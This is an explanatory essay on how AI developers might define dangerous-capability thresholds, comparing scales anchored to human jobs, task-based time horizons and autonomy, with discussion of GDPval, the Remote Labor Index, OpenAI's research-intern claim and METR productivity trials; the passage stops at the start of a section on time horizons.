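# Measuring dangerous AI capability by human jobs, by tasks or by autonomy

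## What a capability scale is and what it can be measured against

A capability scale ranks AI systems by what they can do. Developers of the most advanced systems use such scales to decide when a system has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. They usually make this decision under a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer promises specific safeguards once a system reaches a certain level, such as tighter security around the model's files or limits on who may use it. No one can tell whether a developer has kept that promise unless the level is defined and there is a test for it.

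"Capability" here means what a system can do when people make a serious effort to get it to perform. Propensity is what the system tends to do, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats it as a separate thing to measure. For example, a model that could write a working computer virus may refuse every request for one. The capability threshold is the point on the scale at which stronger safeguards are required. Some developers add a lower, early-warning threshold so that the safeguards are ready before a model reaches the dangerous level.

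Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance, through tools, prompting, training and computing power. Too little effort produces a low score and false reassurance. Burnell and colleagues want testers to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that a model then seems to gain intelligence from the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

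A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, originally measured them mostly on tasks that took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it had to build longer tasks as systems improved. If a system finishes nearly every eight-hour task, the scores can't show whether it could do ten hours' work or a hundred.

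Uplift is how much better people do at something with an AI system's help than without it. A system can give a novice a great deal of uplift even if it cannot do the whole job alone.

### Ladders and equal steps

Most capability scales are ordinal, meaning they rank systems without specifying the distance between ranks. The standard account comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. A nominal scale only sorts things into classes. The other three differ in which relabellings preserve their information, a test that *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to AI. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order, so levels 1 to 5 could be numbered 1, 2, 10, 11 and 500. An interval scale allows only changes of the form ax + b, with a greater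 than zero, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve comparisons between gaps, because (ax₁ + b) − (ax₂ + b) = a(x₁ − x₂). A ratio scale also has a true zero, which gives "twice as much" a meaning.

On a scale with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of human performance, the first step is 40 percentile points and the second is 9. If human skill follows a bell curve, the same steps are 1.28 and 1.04 standard deviations, so the second is nearly as long as the first. Nothing in the scale determines which unit to use, so we can't tell how fast a system improved from the fact that it rose two levels in a year.

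Test scores have the same problem, though they look more like real quantities. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a ten-point gain early on may reflect quite different progress from a ten-point gain later, since the designer could have filled the test with tasks of the same difficulty. The post objects less to quantities that exist outside the test, such as hours of human work or the speed people gain from AI help. These are better units, but they still aren't units of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such units, because every available measure tracks something related to capability but clearly not identical to it. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is a doubling, and so is going from ten hours to twenty, but that doesn't show that the two gains in ability are equal.

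Some researchers assume that the steps on a scale are equal. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades on a rubric from 0 to 5 and treats the result as a ratio scale. It gives two reasons, both matters of convenience: people and language models struggle to draw finer distinctions with a single rubric, and researchers customarily treat ordinal scales with five or more levels this way.

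The capability threshold only requires a scale that ranks systems, since a system is either above the line or below it. The early-warning threshold also requires meaningful distances on the scale, because the warning it gives depends on how far apart the two thresholds are and how fast systems cover that distance. Even a ranking requires one fixed meaning of "more capable". One evaluator may report a system's average score and another an estimate of which skills it has mastered, and *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that such figures are not directly comparable.

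### Three anchors, and a threshold on the rate of progress

A capability scale has to compare a system with something, called its anchor. Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes, runs and corrects software. A manager calls it "a junior engineer". An analyst who tested it reports that it "finishes ten-hour tasks half the time". The server administrator says that it "works unless someone stops it". All three descriptions may be true at once.

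The manager gave a role-based level, which compares the system with a human job or standard of expertise. The analyst gave a task-based level, which is based on scores on specified tasks. Ten hours is the agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length here is the time a skilled person, not the agent, needs to do the task. The description from the server room is an autonomy-based level, which depends on how much the system does without a person directing, approving or correcting it.

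An agent can easily fit some of these descriptions without fitting the others. If the company makes the agent ask permission before each command, it no longer keeps working until someone stops it, but the other two descriptions still hold. The setting reduces its permitted autonomy, which is what users and settings let it do unaided, but not its able autonomy, which is what it could do unaided. If the agent moves from well-defined assignments to a customer who hasn't decided what to order, it may still finish ten-hour tasks but make a poor junior engineer, since part of an engineer's job is finding out what to build. A crude script that copies files all night runs without supervision but has almost no skill. A developer who writes a threshold against one anchor and tests it against another can therefore get the wrong answer even if nobody cheats.

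A rate-of-progress threshold instead describes an effect in the world, in this case how fast AI is improving. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains the concern behind it, which is that if AI agents automate AI research, many years of progress at the current rate might be compressed into months. METR adds that developers have identified this as a key capability to monitor, though a rate of progress is not strictly a capability. A company could reach the threshold with a mediocre agent used by excellent researchers, or by buying more chips. It could also have a brilliant agent and stay below the threshold because experiments take computing time.

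If the speed of research is measured directly, nobody has to guess in advance which skill will increase it. But the evidence arrives only after the speed-up has begun, and someone must then separate the AI's contribution from that of money, chips and staff.

### Google DeepMind's levels of 2023

The two best-known ladders were built to chart progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and not as safety thresholds. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and proposes a series of levels instead of a single endpoint, modelled on the levels of driving automation.

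Their main table has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Above Level 0, "No AI", the levels run:

- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Level 4, Virtuoso, which a later version of the paper renames Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
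- Level 5, Superhuman: better than all humans

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance, and the table has only two values for it, narrow and general. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues therefore put the ChatGPT of September 2023 at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", though it already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level. They classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, as Superhuman and narrow.

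AlphaFold is one reason to keep performance and generality separate, since it performs very well but only on a narrow task. The chatbots of the time had breadth but little depth. Some researchers already called them AGI because of that breadth, but the paper argues that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general in the relevant sense.

Autonomy has a table of its own.

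| Autonomy level | Who does what | General systems likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The human does everything | None needed |
| 1. Tool | The human controls the task and hands over routine parts | None needed; a Competent narrow system will do |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Competent AGI |
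| 4. Expert | The AI leads; the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

The paper separates capability from autonomy because capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Designers and users choose how much to hand over to a system, and may hand over less than it could manage. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people will need to drive by hand when they are learning or when weather blinds the sensors. Risk therefore depends on that choice as well as on capability. A reader who has seen only the main table will miss this, as Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* did when it reported that Google's levels make no reference to autonomous systems. "Expert" is a standard of skill in the capability table and a way of dividing the work in the autonomy table, so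 a threshold at "expert level" would need to specify which meaning applies.

The ladder has a large gap as a measuring instrument. It sets precise-sounding thresholds, such as "at least the 90th percentile", but Morris and colleagues proposed no set of tasks for measuring them and declined to specify what share of tasks a system must pass. They also noted that a system's rating can differ from its everyday performance. They judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that brought out its best work, which is an elicitation problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it.

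The choice of comparison group matters as much as the percentile. The median professional programmer would score very differently on a coding test from the median adult. Google DeepMind has since changed its comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a secondary education, so an unchanged program could score far higher in 2026 than in 2023. Representative samples are also hard to obtain. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes that even the big international school tests underrepresent the world's variety of education, and that baselines drawn from them can inflate claims of "human-level" performance.

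### OpenAI's five levels of 2024

OpenAI showed its staff its own capability scale in July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* described the levels, which do not all refer to the same kind of thing.

| Rung | What it means | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Can hold a conversation in ordinary language | An ability |
| 2. Reasoners | Can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | An ability, set by a human qualification |
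| 3. Agents | Can spend several days taking actions for a user | A mode of operation |
| 4. Innovators | Can come up with new innovations | An ability |
| 5. Organizations | Can do the work of an organisation | A role, though not one that any single person fills |

OpenAI placed itself on the first level of its scale and close to the second. It called the scale a work in progress, to be revised with feedback from employees, investors and the board. In the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was on the scale.

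Because the anchor keeps changing, little connects one level to the next. Solving a hard problem does not require days of unsupervised action, and plenty of organisations do their work without inventing anything. The wording is also loose. Bloomberg's Innovators "come up with new innovations", but in the OpenAI document that Axios quoted they "can aid in invention", which a good search engine can also do. Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" would prove as hard to specify as AGI itself. The list is clear enough as a sketch of a company's ambitions, but somebody would have to rewrite every level before attaching a safeguard to it.

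### Rungs climbed out of order

Real AI systems are hard to place on a scale of numbered levels. Such a scale implies that a system reaches the fourth level after the third, and that one still short of the third is nowhere near the fourth. But the most advanced models reach expert level on many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple, as Morris, Altman and colleagues observe in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed in about the top 3% of expert competitors in a mathematics competition and in about the bottom 16% of people on visual puzzles, if human scores follow a bell curve. By the 2023 percentile bands, its performance was Expert in mathematics and below Competent on the puzzles.

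The abilities grouped under one of OpenAI's rungs could likewise develop separately. A system might produce new results in mathematics, which would put it on the Innovators rung, while still being worse than people at recognising which research is worth doing. Morris and colleagues describe a related case in which models that excel at coding could speed up AI research, much of which is held up by engineering, even if their own research ideas remained limited.

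*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Mathematics and programming are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewarded attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that the same acceleration may not have happened where correctness is harder to verify.

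Google DeepMind's scale handles this better than OpenAI's, because a general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, and individual skills may be far above that. The 2023 paper noted that the order in which systems acquire skills may matter for safety. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues describe a level as a floor with spikes of ability above it, and call a model "jagged" to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. For each task, they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ, and compute z = (x − μ)/σ, capped at, for example, ±3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-values across tasks.

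The Gemini example uses only two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the visual puzzles, which gives an average of 0.49 and an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The newer model was stronger overall and more even. Such figures are fragile, because the mathematics baseline comes from expert competitors and the puzzle baseline from ordinary people. Part of the measured unevenness is therefore a difference between two groups of humans.

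Burnell and colleagues go further and replace the single level with a profile. They propose testing a system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and social cognition, and plotting where it falls in the human range on each. A profile hides less than a single level, but it provides no threshold unless someone first decides which faculties matter for the danger in question. They also concede that researchers have yet to establish how the faculties relate to performance in real work.

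How much the floor matters for danger is an open question. The jaggedness paper argues for watching it because complicated harmful projects combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, so a model with one brilliant skill and little memory or ability to plan may not get far. But it adds that a Competent floor with the wrong combination of spikes might bring risks that the 2023 ladder led people to expect only at higher levels. Morris and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks already look for spikes in areas such as weapons and cyberattack. An overall rating cannot replace those tests, because a system rated below Expert overall may already do one dangerous thing better than any expert. A rising floor still gives developers a reason to test for spikes more often.

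## Setting a level by comparison with a human job

A job draws on many abilities at once, so a developer that compares a system with a worker doesn't have to decide beforehand which abilities matter. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to strengthen safeguards once a system "can replace an entry-level AI researcher". Most people have a rough idea of what that means, but the phrase leaves six choices open, so two careful people could apply it to the same system and reach opposite verdicts.

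### What "can replace a researcher" leaves open

Anyone who defines a capability threshold by a human job has to choose which worker to compare the model with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its employees' assignments change with experience. A beginner gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. Someone more experienced gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. On that evidence, Claude is close to a threshold set at a beginner's level and well below one set at a research leader's. A threshold set at the median researcher's level is harder to test against, because that job mixes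 specified tasks with open-ended ones. A percentile on one test can't separate a beginner from a world-class researcher, because the two do different work.

The comparison also depends on which tools the worker may use. Researchers at AI companies now work with AI agents all day. If the human keeps those agents, a new system has to beat a person assisted by its predecessor, so the threshold rises with every release. Taking the agents away keeps the threshold fixed, but it then describes a way of working that is disappearing. The system's tools and prompts matter too. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work samples, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-5's win rate against human experts by five percentage points with a prompt that told the model to check its output.

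Cost can move the threshold even further. GPT-5 produced its work samples about 90 times faster than the experts, who needed H = 404 minutes per task on average. But somebody has to check the result, and a review took R = 109 minutes. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews its work, and does the task by hand whenever the model's version isn't better than a human's. If the model takes M minutes and wins with probability w, the expected time is

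M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 and w was 0.39, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes. The speed advantage therefore shrinks from 90-fold to 404/360, or 1.12-fold, and the cost advantage shrinks from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. The older GPT-4o won so rarely that the same procedure made the expert slower than working alone. The formula understates the models' advantage a little by counting ties as failures and assuming that nobody reviews human work, but it overstates the advantage by leaving out the cost of a disastrous mistake. A threshold of "human cost or less" therefore needs to specify whether the reviewer's time counts.

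A threshold based on a human job also depends on how much of the job the system must do. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while people still set the direction, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work. A system could cross a threshold of 90% of a researcher's tasks without making the few decisions that separate an assistant from an independent researcher.

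The length of the trial matters because some failures take time to appear. A one-week trial might show that a system can run experiments, but not whether it can recall why the team abandoned an approach three months earlier.

Finally, "replace" may refer to one post or to a whole team. A system that fills one of twenty posts has nineteen colleagues to answer its questions and catch its mistakes, while a system that fills all twenty has none. Posts can also disappear even if the system can't fill any of them. If AI makes each of ten researchers 25% more productive, eight can do what ten did before. An employer might call that replacing two people, but it is uplift, and the system might be useless at either job on its own.

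### Why a job is more than its list of tasks

Economists often estimate how exposed a job is to AI by dividing it into tasks and adding up the ones AI can do. This works if the tasks are independent. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead models jobs in which output depends on multiplying together how well each task is done. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although almost everything else worked.

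If a job has 20 linked tasks and a single failure spoils the result, a system that succeeds at each task 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of a good result, assuming failures are independent. If a human colleague notices and repairs nine in ten failures, the chance that a task fails and stays broken drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of a good result rises to 90% (0.995²⁰).

| Success rate on each task | All 20 succeed, system alone | All 20 succeed, colleague repairs nine failures in ten |
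|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 90% |
| 98% | 67% | 96% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

The system in the second row would score 95% on a task test with or without the colleague, but an employer would find it nearly ready with the colleague and hopeless alone. The example is deliberately harsh, since real failures tend to cluster. If they all fell on the same few occasions, the system working alone could finish the whole job up to 95% of the time. Many mistakes also do little harm. But when tasks are strongly linked, a system can have a good average score and still often fail to finish the job, and the last few points of reliability make a large difference.

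Gans and Goldfarb add that when a machine takes over one task, workers have more time for the tasks it can't do and do them better, which makes those tasks more valuable. Simple exposure scores therefore overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way.

The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models AI as carrying out runs of consecutive steps. Suppose AI can do five of a job's ten steps. If the five are consecutive, a person hands the work over and takes it back only once, but if they alternate with human steps, the repeated handovers may take more time than the AI saves. For this reason, *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that a score which treats tasks as independent will systematically misjudge which jobs are at risk.

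Some tasks also belong together because doing one makes a person better at another. A researcher who cleans the data by hand may notice the error that explains a strange result. The working paper *Workflows and Automation* shows that automating the first few tasks in such a cluster may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more.

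Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, make the general point that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". In a weak bundle, an employer can separate a task at low cost and give it to a machine, and the human job narrows. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but the person stays in the job. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but the specialty is still among the best paid and is hiring at record levels.

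Employment depends on demand and regulation as well as on what machines can do, so a profession may keep all its members long after an AI system could do most of their work. A role-based level should therefore depend on whether a system could do the job rather than on whether employers have given it the job.

### Work samples judged by experts

GDPval comes closest to a standard examination for many professions. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 largely digital occupations from the nine biggest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to write a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance investigation. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. A second expert from the same occupation ranks unlabelled work from the AI system and a human.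 For the published subset of 220 tasks, each comparison took more than an hour.

When the test came out in 2025, the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026) reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. A more recent ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. These points come from comparing models with one another, so they don't measure how far any model is above or below a professional.

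The human comparison has its own weaknesses. Two expert graders agreed only 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used dashes. A win rate also counts all losses equally, although an employer might keep someone whose reports are slightly duller than a colleague's but not someone who makes catastrophic mistakes. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often found its work usable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, and about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

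A high score on GDPval shows much less than the ability to do a whole job. The published tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do at work. The test leaves out tasks that require conversation, a lot of unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, and it supplies context that a worker would have to find. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that it had to find the right data and choose an approach. Much of what a junior employee learns in the first year is how to work from incomplete instructions like these.

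### Projects that a client would pay for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that people had already sold. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

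The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project but dropped it because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. That failure is some of the best evidence for judging a job as a whole. Their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but even two people who each rejected 97.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. Better elicitation may account for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised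 the work until it improved. But an earlier model that already had a longer time limit and better software scored only about 4%, so much of the gain probably comes from the newer models themselves.

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. The gap arises partly because GDPval tests tasks rather than whole projects, and partly because the two tests cover different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models better than the pictures, sound and 3D models that most of the freelance projects require. A threshold that refers to "professional work" would therefore need to name the profession.

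A project that takes a person longer is not necessarily harder for an AI. Success on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer, but success on the freelance index did not. Models could not do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, yet they finished some pieces of digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Measuring this way is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on older models and then used it on new ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Evaluators had to open the 3D file to see this. The AI judge ranked the models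 in nearly the right order, so it could track progress, but a developer using it to test a fixed threshold of 15% would have concluded far too early that the threshold had been reached.

Even these projects cover only part of a job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to people, and every agent gets one brief and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on either test would mean a change in how professionals work, with more delegating and checking, but wouldn't show that AI could replace them.

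### OpenAI's research intern

A company can also announce that its system has reached the level of a human job. In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goals of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI counts a system as an intern if it can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

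This definition settles some of the six choices. People supply the direction and the tasks are well defined, so the system doesn't need to choose problems. But the definition gives no success rate, budget or limit on how often a person may step in. It is also closer to a task-based level than the title suggests, because it omits how an intern learns about the team, asks questions and usually improves over the summer.

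OpenAI's best-known evidence is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as more than three days of research output per human day. But the figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved, so a night an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as one that produces a breakthrough. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

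The spending figures have the same limitation, though they show that researchers find the agents worth using. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. If the threshold required the AI intern to cost no more than a human intern, whether the agents met it might depend on which researcher was using them.

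The agents' success rate is more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to grade the tasks its researchers had given to agents, excluding those with uncertain outcomes, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Yet in the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. Human interns need correcting too, so this doesn't refute the announcement, but an outsider couldn't use these results to determine when the system went from being a helpful tool to being an intern.

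OpenAI also reports more experiments per researcher than ever, and fewer questions in an internal channel for technical help. It acknowledges that its computing power grew at the same time, which could explain some of the extra experiments. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The evidence supports a large change in how OpenAI's researchers work, but only OpenAI has tested whether the job title fits the agents.

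### Felt speed and measured speed

An AI developer might measure how much faster people work with AI, instead of asking whether it could replace them. A trial by METR suggests that people's own estimates of this speedup can be badly wrong. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

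In a trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings. The trial is better evidence than most because the programmers defined the tasks before each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they couldn't create an apparent gain by splitting one job into three. But the result concerns experts on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings or later models.

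METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The newcomers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but the true gain was probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most were missing from the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

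The time spent on each task became hard to measure because programmers often worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR now considers this design unreliable and is trying others, such as shorter and more intensive trials, or deciding whether AI is allowed for each programmer rather than for each task. Assigning by programmer solves some problems with the choice of tasks but makes recruitment even harder.

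In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. Epoch AI instead had AI models estimate how long an experienced programmer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex software. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This result depends on the models' estimates and on the assumption that someone would have wanted all that work done by hand.

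### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in a baseline period, which it gives as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. It warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI increased their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

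Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how much more research eight times as much code would imply. Let Y be research output, c the amount of code and o the amount of everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, reading results and discussing them. The simplest model is

Y = c^β · o^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code increases by a factor M and everything else stays the same, research output increases by M^β. Kwa takes β to be one half, which gives √8, or 2.83.

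Limited time to think about results doesn't necessarily make the true gain smaller, because researchers wouldn't have produced eight times as much code if code were useful only in fixed proportion to thinking. In that case they would have needed at most twice the code, since half their time was already free for other work at the start and they could at most have doubled the thinking. Kwa's estimate of the gain stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily one kind of work can substitute for the other. This stability is partly luck. If M is the multiple of code produced, the term that governs the sensitivity is −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is about 7.39, close to the actual value of eight.

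The estimate is more sensitive to the other assumptions. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding instead of 50%, the gain would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. He also allows for AI speeding up trivial code more than important code, and gets a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code they barely need because it now takes little effort or because it is fun. Kwa still considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, since AI probably also helps with work other than coding, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

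Research speeds up by less than individual researchers do, because they share a limited supply of chips. Kwa uses a formula in which research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, a 2.83-fold gain per researcher speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. His central estimate of a 2.5-fold gain gives about 1.7. Eight times as much code therefore makes research less than twice as fast, and doubling the speed would take a gain of about 3.5-fold per researcher. Anthropic has already met another bottleneck, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

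### The strengths and weaknesses of a job as a yardstick

The main attraction of a role-based level is that people who know nothing about AI tests can picture it. A minister or a board member can imagine a company with a thousand extra junior researchers, but few could say what follows from a test score of 74%. A real job also includes work that task lists tend to omit, such as finding out what the boss meant, coordinating with colleagues and knowing when to stop. An evaluator who asks whether the system could do the job has to consider all of these, even if nobody has thought of a test for them.

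The human job used as a benchmark changes while people are measuring AI against it. At Anthropic, engineers who used to write code now mostly direct and review it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes how bundles of tasks can split and regroup, which changes the boundaries of occupations. According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, AI can regroup jobs without automating anything, just by making it easier to hand work over. The same paper finds that a senior job may survive while the less expert role beneath it disappears. An entry-level researcher is therefore a risky benchmark, since that job may be among the first to disappear.

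A developer could fix the comparison in time, for example to an entry-level researcher of 2023 with the tools of 2023. The comparison would then keep its meaning, but it would get harder to test every year. METR already struggles to find programmers who will work without AI for $50 an hour. A developer could instead ask people whether the system could do the job, as Anthropic did when it surveyed its staff about replacing an entry-level researcher. A survey is much cheaper, but it relies on the kind of impression that proved wrong in METR's first trial.

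The other weakness is that comparison with a whole job tends to give a yes-or-no verdict, and to give it late. Progress on individual tasks looks gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little sign of sudden jumps. Asking whether AI can replace a worker hides this progress until it can do nearly every part of the job. In the example of 20 linked tasks, a system with a 95% success rate on each would fail as a replacement almost two times in three. If one of those tasks were dangerous on its own, the system could already do it 19 times out of 20.

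## Setting a level by performance on a set of tasks

A test of many separate tasks can show gradual progress that a comparison with a whole job hides. The simplest level to set is a pass mark, such as solving 80% of a list of hacking problems. A pass mark is easy to check, but it means little to anyone who hasn't seen the list, and a developer who adds harder problems has to choose a new pass mark. A time horizon gives the result in hours of skilled human work, so a threshold set in hours can in principle stay in use after the original test is replaced. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and every step of its procedure affects the result.

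### From tasks to hours

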